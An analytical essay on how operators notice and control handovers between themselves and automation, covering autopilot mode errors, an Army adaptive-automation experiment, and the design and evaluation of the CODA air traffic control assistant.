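An ownership label helps only if the operator looks at it, and a busy operator may not be looking when it changes. Designers therefore add transition feedback, such as a chime when a driver takes back control of the car. Airliners have signaled changes of autopilot mode for decades, so they are a good place to study whether operators notice.

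### The mode panel and the Strasbourg crash

An autopilot has many modes, each a different rule for flying the aircraft. One holds an altitude, another descends at a set number of feet per minute, and a third descends at a set angle. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the names of the active modes. When a mode changes, the new name appears, typically with a box around it for about ten seconds.

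Pilots are more likely to make mode errors, acting as if a different mode were active, when modes change without a direct command. Some of these changes are routine, as when an autopilot climbing to a selected altitude switches by itself to levelling off. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes less predictable changes, caused by the system's internal logic, flight conditions or how the system interprets the pilot's input.

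On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, and a separate button selected which. In angle mode the window beside the knob would have shown "-3.3", while in rate mode "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. French investigators thought the crew had most likely confused the modes or selected the wrong value, though they could not rule out a fault in the control panel.

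At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute. The aircraft was descending nearly four times as fast, losing 1,000 feet every 18 seconds.

If the crew did confuse the modes, the autopilot had not changed mode behind their backs. They believed in a change that had never happened. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, summarise a classification by Silva and Hansman that separates this mistake from two others:

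| What the automation does | What the operator believes | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes mode | The mode is the same as before | A conspicuous signal |
| Stays in the same mode | The mode has changed | Training and cross-checks of the active mode |
| Changes to one mode | It has changed to a different one | A signal and cross-checks |

Transition feedback can't correct the mistake in the middle row, because no transition occurs. The crew can discover the mistake only by checking which mode is still active, which the Airbus displayed throughout the descent.

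### Displayed but not noticed

According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover a mistaken belief about the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, rather than from the displays. For example, it may fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter draw on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots. They paraphrase one complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

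For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself.

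Some pilots looked at a mode announcement but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path. For the signal to work, the pilot has to look in time, take in the new mode and know what the aircraft will do in that mode. A brighter box helps pilots look in time but doesn't help them understand the mode. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

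Uncommanded changes are particularly easy to miss because pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look for confirmation of what they expect, as Olson described. Woods and Sarter argue that unusual and fast-moving situations demand more monitoring and communication, including with the automation. If so, a mode announcement is most likely to matter when the crew has the least attention to spare for it. After an accident, reviewers who know which indication was critical may say that all the necessary data was available, but a system can display data without the crew having a realistic chance of noticing it.

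### The Army's handover experiment

Asking the operator to consent to each handover is one way to make sure they notice it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

The aviators used a desktop program, not a realistic aircraft simulator, and did four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, retuning radios when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balancing the fuel in two tanks. The software could take over any of these jobs.

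The software used workload estimates, not sensor readings, to decide when a task should change hands. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, and the software looked up the score for the current combination. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software chose the task whose automation would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it chose a task to give back to the operator.

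The experiment varied two features:

- **Manner of handover.** In "voluntary" runs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In "forced" runs, the software moved the task by itself.
- **Transparency.** In "transparent" runs, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and gave the aviator some influence over the software's decisions. In "opaque" runs, the aviator had only the task switches.

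A voluntary handover is approval as defined here. A forced handover is more restrictive than a veto, because the aviator could neither stop it nor reclaim the task afterwards. The comparison therefore varied both consent and the ability to reclaim the task. The task switches were present in every run, so the "opaque" runs omitted the explanation but still gave some indication of what the automation was doing.

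Each aviator completed all four combinations in ten-minute runs, and the order varied between aviators. The researchers measured workload with questionnaires, ratings every 30 seconds, pupil size and heart activity. To measure situation awareness, they froze the program and asked about the current state of the tasks (perception), their meaning (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection).

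The table gives averages for some of the measures. The last column shows which feature had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | None |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | Transparency |
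| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | Transparency |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | Handover |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Handover |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | Both |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | Transparency |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | None |
| Use of automation (share of time) | 6% | 15% | 14% | 9% | None |
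| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% | Handover |

For comprehension and projection, the effect of one feature also depended significantly on the other. The tracking and fuel scores showed no significant effects.

### Why the case for hiding the panel fails

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload and weakened awareness, and they recommend opaque displays as the default. Their averages don't support this. With the transparent panel, aviators multitasked better and responded better to the warning lights, and neither the two workload ratings nor the physiological measures changed significantly.

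According to the text, opaque displays improved both the comprehension and projection components of situation awareness, but the averages show better comprehension and much worse projection. Swapped column labels can't explain the discrepancy, because switching them back would only move the mismatch from projection to comprehension.

The statistical method may explain the contradiction about workload. The researchers combined ten workload measures into seven components, tested those together, and found a significant effect of transparency (p = 0.002) and a significant interaction with the manner of handover (p = 0.006). But such components have no natural direction, so their signs can be reversed without changing the result. Readers have to check the original measures to learn whether a difference means more workload or less, and those that changed significantly favour the panel.

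The large gain in projection may be weak evidence about automation, though, because one of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is unrelated to who holds a task.

### What consent did for awareness

The evidence on how tasks are handed over is more consistent. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 when handovers were voluntary and 0.64 when they were forced. In one of the comprehension questions, aviators had to identify which tasks had been automated during the previous round, an almost direct measure of whether they had noticed the changes.

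Comprehension was lowest, at 0.57, when handovers were forced and the panel displayed the software's reasons, so the explanations did not make up for taking the decision away from the pilot. This fits the cockpit evidence, but it has a simple explanation, since people who operate a switch themselves have good reason to remember it. The result supports involving the operator in the handover, but it doesn't show that approval works better than a good announcement, because the experiment did not test forced changes announced by a chime or message.

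Aviators scored lower on perception when handovers were voluntary, averaging about 0.56 against 0.64 otherwise, and considering the suggestions may have taken their attention away from the lights and gauges. The manner of handover had no significant effect on overall workload (p = 0.205), although the researchers had expected voluntary handovers to reduce it.

Radio performance was much better with voluntary handovers (about 69 versus 44). The software may sometimes have moved the radio task in the middle of a message, so that whoever received it had missed the beginning, but the experiment did not test this.

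### Trust without a test of wrong actions

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers improved trust. Their combined trust measure differed significantly with the manner of handover (p = 0.002) but not with transparency (p = 0.098), and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.131). Neither the aviators' stated trust nor the share of time they used automation changed significantly. The only single measure with a significant effect was how much they looked at the fuel task while the software was doing it (p = 0.049).

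The researchers interpret less looking as more trust, but gaze alone cannot separate trust from two other explanations. An aviator who hasn't chosen a handover may look at the task to find out what has happened, and one who can choose may hand over the fuel task when it needs little watching.

Less looking doesn't show calibrated reliance either, because looking away from software that makes mistakes could just as well be overreliance. The software was designed to perform at about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, and its mistakes were visible or audible. For example, the aviator heard static after the software tuned a radio to the wrong channel. Vogl and colleagues do not report how often aviators noticed such mistakes or took a task back because of them, and in forced runs aviators couldn't take a task back. The experiment therefore measured stated trust, use of automation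 and monitoring, but not acceptance of wrong actions.

### Who should trigger a change

In the Army experiment, the software always set the timing of proposed changes. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed studies with other triggers, including the operator's command, a drop in the operator's performance, physiological signs of overload, and events such as an equipment fault.

Operators generally preferred to command changes themselves, which reduces surprises but adds work when they most want help. In one study in the review, Kidwell and colleagues found that people supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they commanded the changes than when a drop in performance triggered them, but their workload was higher. In another, Li and colleagues had students move a simulated robot arm with automation that could change on command or when performance dropped. Combining the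 two triggers generally gave better performance and lower workload than the alternatives. Participants still preferred their own commands to the performance trigger, which had sometimes changed the automation unexpectedly and confused them.

People can also prefer a less effective system. Itoh and Inagaki tested collision avoidance in a driving simulator. A system that overrode the driver's steering was more effective than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel, but drivers rated it as less acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that takes over what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

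*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) appears to offer firmer evidence. This meta-analysis pools the results of 35 studies of adaptive automation relevant to industrial work. The benefit, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores), was about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and handling failures, 0.50 for workload and 0.40 for trust. A *g* of 0.35 would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 64% of people without it.

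These figures are too weak to settle a design question. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't check the selection or repeat the calculation. Johnson also promises statistics on how much the studies disagree, but doesn't give them. All the pooled results are reported as approximations, and the three confidence intervals given all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate. That would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways.

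Another problem is that Johnson pools studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work, so the average depends on how many of each it includes. O'Hara and Higgins criticise several experiments for using only a manual comparison, because any benefit might come from having automation at all. They find mixed effects on workload, and expect adaptive automation to reduce it relative to manual work but often to increase it relative to fixed automation.

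Johnson ranks triggers based on the operator's state first, those based on events second and those based on drops in performance last, but gives no figures for the ranking. One plausible reason for caution about performance triggers is that an operator may experience the takeover as a reprimand. Experiments by Sauer and colleagues, which Johnson cites, lend some independent support to this caution, since performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with the alternatives. O'Hara and Higgins also point out that a performance trigger acts only after performance has dropped. But the ranking doesn't show that measuring the operator's state would work in a real control room, where movement and noise can distort the readings.

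The nuclear designs that O'Hara and Higgins examined left changes in task ownership to the operator. At the company NuScale, which they visited in 2016, designers had divided reactor start-up into automatic sequences, and operators would check the result of each one before starting the next. This puts each handover at a natural break in the work, when the operator already has a reason to look.

### Frequent switching

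If a reading hovers around a trigger's threshold, the task can move back and forth between the operator and the automation. Physiological readings are especially prone to this because they change quickly. O'Hara and Higgins compare the problem to "chattering" alarms, which sound and clear repeatedly as a measurement drifts across a limit.

Separate limits for handing a task over and handing it back, as in the Army software, reduce rapid switching. If the software automates a task when workload rises above 70 and returns it below 50, a reading that wobbles between 69 and 71 causes one change instead of dozens. Taylor and colleagues, in a study that O'Hara and Higgins review, also suggest a slight delay so the software responds only to lasting conditions, but this makes an overloaded operator wait longer for help.

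Each change has to save more attention than it uses. If a change takes $c$ seconds of the operator's attention, and automation frees a share $f$ of that attention while it holds the task, then handing the task over and back is worthwhile only if the automation holds it for a time $T$ such that

$$T > \frac{2c}{f}$$

If each change takes five seconds and automation frees a quarter of the operator's attention, the automation would have to keep the task for more than 40 seconds for the handover to be worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative. O'Hara and Higgins found no research that establishes a minimum time between changes.

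There is evidence that switching a task between operator and automation disrupts the operator's work. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris with an aid that switched on and off, and changes in either direction disrupted their play. The changes followed a fixed schedule, so some may have come at bad moments that a better trigger would have avoided. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching harmed performance when people were already busy. Johnson mentions, but does not identify, a study in which frequent or unexplained changes made users distrust the automation.

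Yet occasional switching can help people catch errors. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. Some periodically had to take over the monitoring. After monitoring by hand for a while, they were about 66% better at detecting failures of the automation. It was the only study O'Hara and Higgins found that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage such failures. Unlike the trust measures in the Army experiment, its results directly show whether people noticed the failures.

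Most of these studies tested students on simplified tasks, so any effect could be much larger or smaller for professional crews. The findings are a reason to avoid rapid switching, but not to leave a task with the machine indefinitely.

### Advance notice

Neither review establishes how much warning an operator needs before a handover. Johnson recommends showing the current mode and the reason for a change, which isn't the same as announcing the change beforehand. O'Hara and Higgins recommend alerts that interrupt as little as possible, but an alert that never interrupts is easy to miss.

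The delay that keeps a task from switching rapidly back and forth could also give the operator notice. If the software waits ten seconds to see whether a high workload lasts, it can use that time to announce the likely change. If the operator can cancel the change during those seconds, the delay is also a veto window. No experiment in either review tests this combination, and the announcement would take some of the operator's attention.

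As with the Shannon advisories, the signal must also show what will happen if the operator does nothing. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes switchable modes for supervising uncrewed naval vessels and acknowledges that these could confuse operators about who is in control. In the "human-approved" mode, the system acts when the operator explicitly approves or when a visible countdown ends. Despite the mode's name, the countdown gives the operator a veto. A proposed lock would keep critical tasks in this mode throughout a mission, so operators would not have to notice a change to full autonomy.

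Some handovers happen too suddenly for the system to warn operators, because it hasn't predicted the event that causes them. The automation system for General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, returns to manual operation after an abnormal event such as an emergency reactor shutdown, so operators take over when the plant needs the most attention. In these cases, the display has to help them understand the situation quickly after the change.

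When changes are predictable, the useful length of notice depends on how far ahead the software can forecast. The Army program projected workload only five seconds ahead, while some air traffic controllers have asked for several minutes' notice.

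## An air traffic control assistant that combines all three mechanisms: CODA

The air traffic controllers who asked for several minutes' notice were reviewing CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), a research prototype for controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports. CODA uses approval in one mode and veto in another, and its screen shows whether the controller or the software holds each task. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules and how controllers helped shape them.

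The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the European air traffic research programme, lists CODA as a project with nine partners and about €1.9 million in EU funding, running from September 2023 to February 2026. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes CODA as an enabler and not a tool in itself. It determines when an AI assistant should take over some of the work, but the project did not include developing the assistants.

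The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on AI, uses Level 2 for systems that work with a human under human oversight. In cooperation (Level 2A), the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration (Level 2B), the human and the system can change their strategy and division of tasks in real time, which requires them to communicate and share an understanding of the situation. CODA's changing division of work resembles Level 2B, but Veyrié and colleagues call it an early study of requirements, not a mature Level 2B system. The level describes how the human and the system divide the work, so a system can qualify even if its operators rarely catch errors.

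### Three modes and the meaning of silence

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the situation and informs the controller | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light (approval) | Recommends taking a task and waits | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong (veto) | Announces that it is taking a task, then takes it | CODA takes the task |

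Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. They thought more would confuse controllers, while two would not distinguish a recommendation from an action. But silence means refusal in the second mode and consent in the third, and a controller may not notice the change.

In manual mode, controllers can still hand a task to CODA, but CODA cannot suggest or start a handover. CODA is partly adaptable as well as adaptive, because the controller can return to manual mode, refuse a recommendation, veto a handover or reclaim a task.

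The controller lacked some of this formal authority in an earlier stage of the design. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues assumed for the time being that the controller could not override CODA. Their 15 interface guidelines did include an undo function to guard against accidental inputs.

### Tasks that CODA may never take

A controller's most important duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart, and CODA may never take it over. CODA also may not detect or resolve conflicts between aircraft, handle emergencies, put aircraft into holding patterns or change their course, height or speed to keep them apart. If an aircraft is in a known or suspected conflict, CODA may not take any task connected with it.

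Other tasks are eligible only in some circumstances:

| Task | CODA may help | The controller keeps the task |
|---|---|---|
| Change a transponder code | The change is routine | The situation is abnormal or critical to safety |
| Assign a standard arrival route | The assignment follows the usual pattern | The route is part of resolving a conflict |
| Prepare a handover to the next sector | The transfer is routine | The two sectors are still negotiating |
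| Change an aircraft's speed | The change smooths the flow of traffic | The change keeps aircraft apart |
| Give an aircraft a shorter route | The route is free of conflicts | The route resolves or avoids a conflict |

An eligible task must also have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. These limits protect against overreliance without depending on anyone's vigilance. If a controller fails to stop a mistaken handover of a routine task, the result should be less serious than in the Patriot shootdowns.

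The limits work only as well as the software can apply them, and the last two rows of the table depend on the controller's purpose. A controller may give the same speed instruction to smooth the flow or to keep two aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that a controller may also be delaying an instruction on purpose, for example to keep options open for the order of arrivals, or because two aircraft might interact in a way that no system yet counts as a conflict. CODA cannot detect such a plan. The flight computers that delete altitude limits after a runway change have the same weakness. When CODA misjudges the controller's purpose, the controller has to notice the mistake and reject, veto or reclaim the task.

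Three former controllers told Marsman and colleagues that "critical" should instead mean needing action within a limited time, and that CODA could help greatly with such tasks. At a later workshop, two controllers thought that whether holding was critical depended on the number of aircraft, but the final rules exclude holding altogether. The stricter rules give busy controllers less relief. But urgent tasks suit CODA's third mode badly, because a task that needs action within seconds leaves little time for a veto.

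### Columns, pending tasks and reclaiming

CODA's screen shows each flight as a card with its tasks attached. The card sits in either the controller's column or CODA's, and moves to the other when ownership changes. A timeline shows recent and upcoming work, with horizontal lines marking the deadlines for reviewing or carrying out tasks.

An earlier version had a third column for unassigned tasks. Controllers questioned why these needed a separate place, and the designers removed the column. With two columns, even a task that nobody has assigned appears to have an owner.

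In approval mode, when CODA recommends taking a task, the task's card moves from the controller's column to a pending position between the columns. The controller still owns the task, but could glance at the screen and think that CODA has it, and then nobody would do it. Keeping the card in the controller's column, with a marker for the proposal, would avoid this ambiguity.

In the veto mode, the controller can cancel CODA's action by reclaiming the task before the commit point, when CODA starts to carry it out. This returns the card to the controller's column and logs the event. After the commit point, the controller can still resume ownership but has to use normal procedures to correct whatever CODA has done. Controllers can also reclaim several tasks at once if they concern the same aircraft or are of the same type.

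The prototype has its own screen, separate from the radar display. Veyrié and colleagues regard this as a compromise for research. A separate screen makes it obvious which information comes from CODA, but the controller has one more thing to watch. On the radar display, CODA's messages would be beside the aircraft concerned, but controllers might confuse them with information from certified systems. The researchers favour showing each task's owner and the veto control near the aircraft, clearly marked as CODA's, and putting longer explanations elsewhere.

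### Five questions for an explanation

CODA attaches a short explanation to each proposal or change of ownership. The designers built these explanations around five questions that a controller might ask:

| Controller's question | What CODA shows |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The new mode, the new owner or the proposed handover |
| Which flight or task is affected? | The aircraft or task, with its current and proposed owner |
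| Why now? | The trigger, such as high predicted traffic |
| What happens next? | What CODA will do if the controller does nothing |
| What can I do? | The options available, such as approve, reject, veto or reclaim |

The fourth answer would have helped the Shannon controllers, whose approval and veto advisories looked alike until the time to respond ran out. It also lessens the problem that silence has opposite effects in CODA's second and third modes, provided the controller reads the answer.

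The third answer is weaker because "Traffic will be high" explains why CODA is offering help now, but not why it classed this particular task as safe to take. A controller who suspects that CODA has mistaken a separation instruction for a routine one needs the second reason. "Speed change to smooth flow; no conflict detected" would show the assumption, and a controller who was using the speed change to keep two aircraft apart could spot the error at once. At the last workshop, controllers asked what CODA was doing and what its task codes meant. In response, the researchers recommended describing what CODA will change, when, and under what constraints.

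### How CODA chooses a mode

CODA selects its mode from three indices. Traffic ($T$) reflects the number of aircraft and the complexity of their paths, and task load ($L$) reflects the routine work waiting for the controller. Mental state ($M$) is estimated from signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. Each index is low (1), medium (2) or high (3). A high $M$ means that the controller has little spare capacity and needs more support, although Veyrié and colleagues sometimes call this index "readiness".

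Each index has a current value $X_c$ and a predicted value $X_p$. CODA combines them into a score, using weights $w_c$ and $w_p$ that add up to 1:

$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p$$

The overall score is the highest of the three:

$$S = \max(S_T, S_L, S_M)$$

If the mental-state reading is missing or its confidence is below a minimum, CODA leaves out $S_M$. The rules then compare $S$ with four thresholds. Moving up to a mode requires a higher score than staying in it, and the score has to remain beyond the threshold for a minimum time. The Army's handover software used the same precautions against rapid switching, and the nuclear reviewers recommended them.

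Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights, thresholds or times. All the numbers below are invented for illustration, including $w_c = 0.4$, $w_p = 0.6$ and a minimum confidence of 0.7.

| Change of mode | Score required | For at least | Extra condition in the listed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to approval | 2.0 or more | 20 seconds | None |
| Approval to veto | 2.5 or more | 20 seconds | The mental-state reading must be reliable |
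| Veto to approval | 2.1 or less | 60 seconds | Also happens if the reading is lost |
| Approval to manual | 1.5 or less | 60 seconds | Also happens if the reading is lost |

Suppose that CODA is in manual mode and several aircraft are about to enter the sector. Traffic is medium now and CODA predicts that it will be high, while task load and mental state are medium and should stay so. The scores are

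$$S_T = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.6, \qquad S_L = S_M = 2.0$$

A sensor has slipped, however, and confidence in the mental-state reading is only 0.5, so CODA ignores $S_M$ and takes the higher of the other two scores, 2.6. After 20 seconds it enters the approval mode. The score is also high enough for the veto mode, but the unreliable reading blocks that step. If a routine transponder code needs changing, CODA can propose to take the task, but the controller keeps it unless they agree.

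With a confidence of 0.8, the overall score would still be 2.6, but CODA would enter the veto mode and take the task unless the controller stopped it. The mental-state reading does not raise the score in either case. It only determines whether CODA can enter the veto mode, and under the listed rules a reliable reading that the controller is fresh and alert would also allow this. This doesn't match Veyrié and colleagues' example elsewhere, in which CODA enters the veto mode when a reliable reading shows that the controller has little in reserve and both traffic and task load are high.

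### What happens when the reading is lost

Veyrié and colleagues contradict themselves about what CODA should do when it loses the mental-state reading. In the text, they write that CODA relies on traffic and task load and goes no higher than the approval mode, or stays in manual mode if its safety settings require it. But in their listed rules, losing the reading always sends CODA from the approval mode back to manual.

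The difference would matter most on a busy shift. Suppose the sensor slips while CODA is in the veto mode and the traffic score is 2.6. According to the text, CODA can drop to the approval mode and stay there, but according to the list, it drops to the approval mode and then to manual, withdrawing its help when the controller has the most to do. The rule for leaving manual mode doesn't require a mental-state reading, so CODA returns to the approval mode 20 seconds later because of the traffic score. If the last rule applies for as long as the reading is missing, CODA immediately drops to manual again and repeats the cycle every 20 seconds, which the minimum times were supposed to prevent.

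The version in the text is better because in approval mode a controller decides on every handover, so CODA can offer help without knowing the controller's mental state. Deleting the extra condition from the last rule would remove the contradiction. An organisation that prefers manual mode in these circumstances would also have to prevent the return to a higher level of automation. The rules should also specify what happens to tasks that CODA already holds when the mode changes, because a busy controller can easily miss a task that is returned without notice.

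### When mental state alone raises the mode

The second contradiction comes from taking the highest of the three scores. In a table that explains the indices, Veyrié and colleagues write that a high mental-state value can support a higher mode when traffic or task load also indicates demand, but the formula has no such requirement.

If a very tired controller works a night shift with low traffic and few tasks, traffic and task load both score 1.0, and mental state scores 3.0 with high confidence. The overall score is 3.0, so CODA moves up to the veto mode even though there is hardly any work to take over.

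The ban on separation tasks would still apply, which limits the harm. But taking routine work from a drowsy operator may make them even less alert, and a veto is a poor safeguard when the operator is unlikely to notice the announcement. Another reason for caution came from the former controllers consulted by Marsman and colleagues, who said that some stress helps controllers work efficiently. Marsman and colleagues therefore wanted CODA to distinguish effective from ineffective stress, which a single three-level index cannot do.

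The three indices each have a current and a predicted value, and each value has three levels, which gives $3^6 = 729$ possible configurations. With the invented weights and thresholds, 386 of them score high enough for the veto mode. In 32 of those, mental state alone is responsible, while traffic and task load are both too low even for the approval mode. That is about one in 12, but the share of escalations in practice may differ because the configurations are not equally likely.

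A simple correction is to count mental state only when traffic or task load has reached the threshold for the approval mode. The night-shift score would then be 1.0, and CODA would stay in manual mode. Controllers at the last workshop suggested alerting a supervisor when someone is tired or overloaded, which suits this case better than a change of mode.

The formula has the same effect for traffic. According to the table, high traffic should lead to the veto mode when combined with high task load and a reliable mental-state reading. In the worked case, task load is only medium, yet CODA would enter the veto mode as soon as the reading became reliable, because the formula uses the highest index regardless of how the others combine with it.

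Veyrié and colleagues also developed a decision tree to make the policy easier to inspect. It sorts the 729 configurations with a short series of questions that lead to a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. With the example limit of four questions, the tree has at most 16 endings and ignores at least two of the six values for each configuration. This makes the tree readable but does not show that the threshold rules are sound. A program could check the rules by running them on all 729 configurations and listing those that break the conditions in the table.

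The researchers also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in given situations, to compare the policy with people's expectations. These judgements can expose a rule that people find strange, but there are too few to cover every configuration even once. They are also opinions about which mode is right, so they don't show whether that mode helped anyone.

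### What controllers said at the workshops

The researchers held three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part, including eight expert controllers with more than 15 years' experience each.

| Workshop | Expert controllers | Other outside participants | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 4 | 3 student controllers | Tasks that CODA might support, and first sketches |
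| July 2024 | 2 | 2 engineering students | An intermediate prototype |
| October 2024 | 2 | None | The final interface |

In July 2024, participants asked for a clear way to cancel a handover in the veto mode, and the designers at first allowed five seconds to do so. Controllers at the October workshop called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. Their objection fits the Shannon experiment, where a five-second window would have closed before many controllers answered. Veyrié and colleagues recommend a longer or adjustable window but do not specify a length.

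The controllers also suggested that they should be able to take a task back if CODA hadn't started it. This can give them more time than extending the countdown by a few seconds. If CODA announces a task with a 10-second veto window and starts it 80 seconds after the window closes, the controller has 90 seconds to stop it. If CODA starts as soon as the countdown ends, being able to take the task back adds no time. The controller therefore needs to see when CODA will start the task as well as the countdown.

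Controllers wanted to see mode changes on the timeline five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic. They said three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". To give five minutes' notice, CODA has to predict all the indices it uses at least that far ahead, and its forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

Controllers also wanted a simple "fatigue" alert instead of a constant display of their mental state, with details available on request. They asked for a symbol beside any value that CODA had changed. They recommended using CODA in moderation so that they would keep their skills.

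A controller said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." This demand is reasonable, because help that needs constant checking may save no work. But approval and veto catch errors only if the controller checks, so the demand is compatible with good oversight only if checking is quick or CODA is almost always right.

The workshops are good evidence of problems that the designers had overlooked, since a single experienced controller can be enough to reveal one, but they are weak evidence for particular numbers. The judgments on the veto window, reclaiming and advance notice all come from the October workshop, which had two controllers. The eight experts were also instructors at ENAC, where some of the researchers work, and Veyrié and colleagues accept that these instructors may have been unusually open to automation. No one measured how long controllers need to veto a handover in realistic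 traffic.

### The Madrid simulation

Four controllers tried CODA in a real-time simulation in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. They used a realistic workstation and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. In one scenario traffic rose steadily, in another it fell after a busy period, and in a third it peaked suddenly twice.

The system they used was simpler than the one Veyrié and colleagues describe. For technical reasons, it assigned whole flights rather than separate tasks. At the low level of autonomy, CODA proposed flights for the AI assistant to manage, and the controller had to approve them. At the high level, CODA assigned selected flights automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the AI's aircraft.

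Handing over a flight is a bigger decision than handing over a transponder code, because it covers all the routine instructions the aircraft may need. The simulation therefore couldn't test whether CODA can separate routine tasks from critical ones on the same flight, which is central to its safety limits. Bonelli also doesn't mention a countdown before automatic assignments. If there was none, controllers at the high level could reclaim flights but couldn't veto assignments in advance.

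Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Controllers found the allocation of flights logical and their responsibilities relatively clear. Cost efficiency and the number of aircraft passing through the sector did not measurably improve in the simulation, but Bonelli still expects CODA to increase capacity.

Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the AI's aircraft. The need for monitoring is a general problem for supervised automation. As an invented example, a flight might take 60 seconds of a controller's attention during an eight-minute crossing of the sector. If the controller hands it over to the assistant but checks it for four seconds in every 30, the monitoring takes 64 seconds and saves nothing.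 An assistant can therefore do much of the work without reducing the controller's workload. Checking less often would save effort, but the controller would miss more of the assistant's mistakes.

The project's own accounts differ on workload. When CODA (2025) announced in July that its full validation report, deliverable D6.3, was available, it said that workload, stress and fatigue had improved in the validation activities. Those activities included a concept workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the Madrid exercise, so the improvement may have come from the workshop or the smaller simulation. Bonelli's statement deserves more weight for the Madrid simulation because it is more specific.

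Four participants are too few to show whether workload changed. With one observation per controller, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125 even if workload fell for all four. The lack of a significant change is therefore weak evidence that workload stayed the same. The reported improvements also call for caution, because Bonelli gives no figures for their size or for the variation between controllers.

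CODA's predictions of workload and fatigue agreed reasonably well with expectations, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Measurements of the controllers' current state from brain activity were reliable for all four. The uneven forecasts make it difficult to give controllers the five-minute notice they requested, because current readings alone are not enough to warn of a change that far ahead.

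### What nobody measured

Neither Veyrié and colleagues nor Bonelli reports whether controllers accepted wrong proposals or failed to stop wrong assignments, or how often they rejected good ones. Judging whether reliance was calibrated requires both rates. Bonelli also doesn't report the number of approvals or reclaimed flights, or compare the low and high levels of autonomy.

The fall in conflicts doesn't show whether the controllers would catch the AI assistant's mistakes. If the assistant managed its aircraft well, conflicts could fall even if the controllers never checked its work. The controllers' good opinion of the allocation doesn't show this either, because people can find a system logical and still miss its mistakes.

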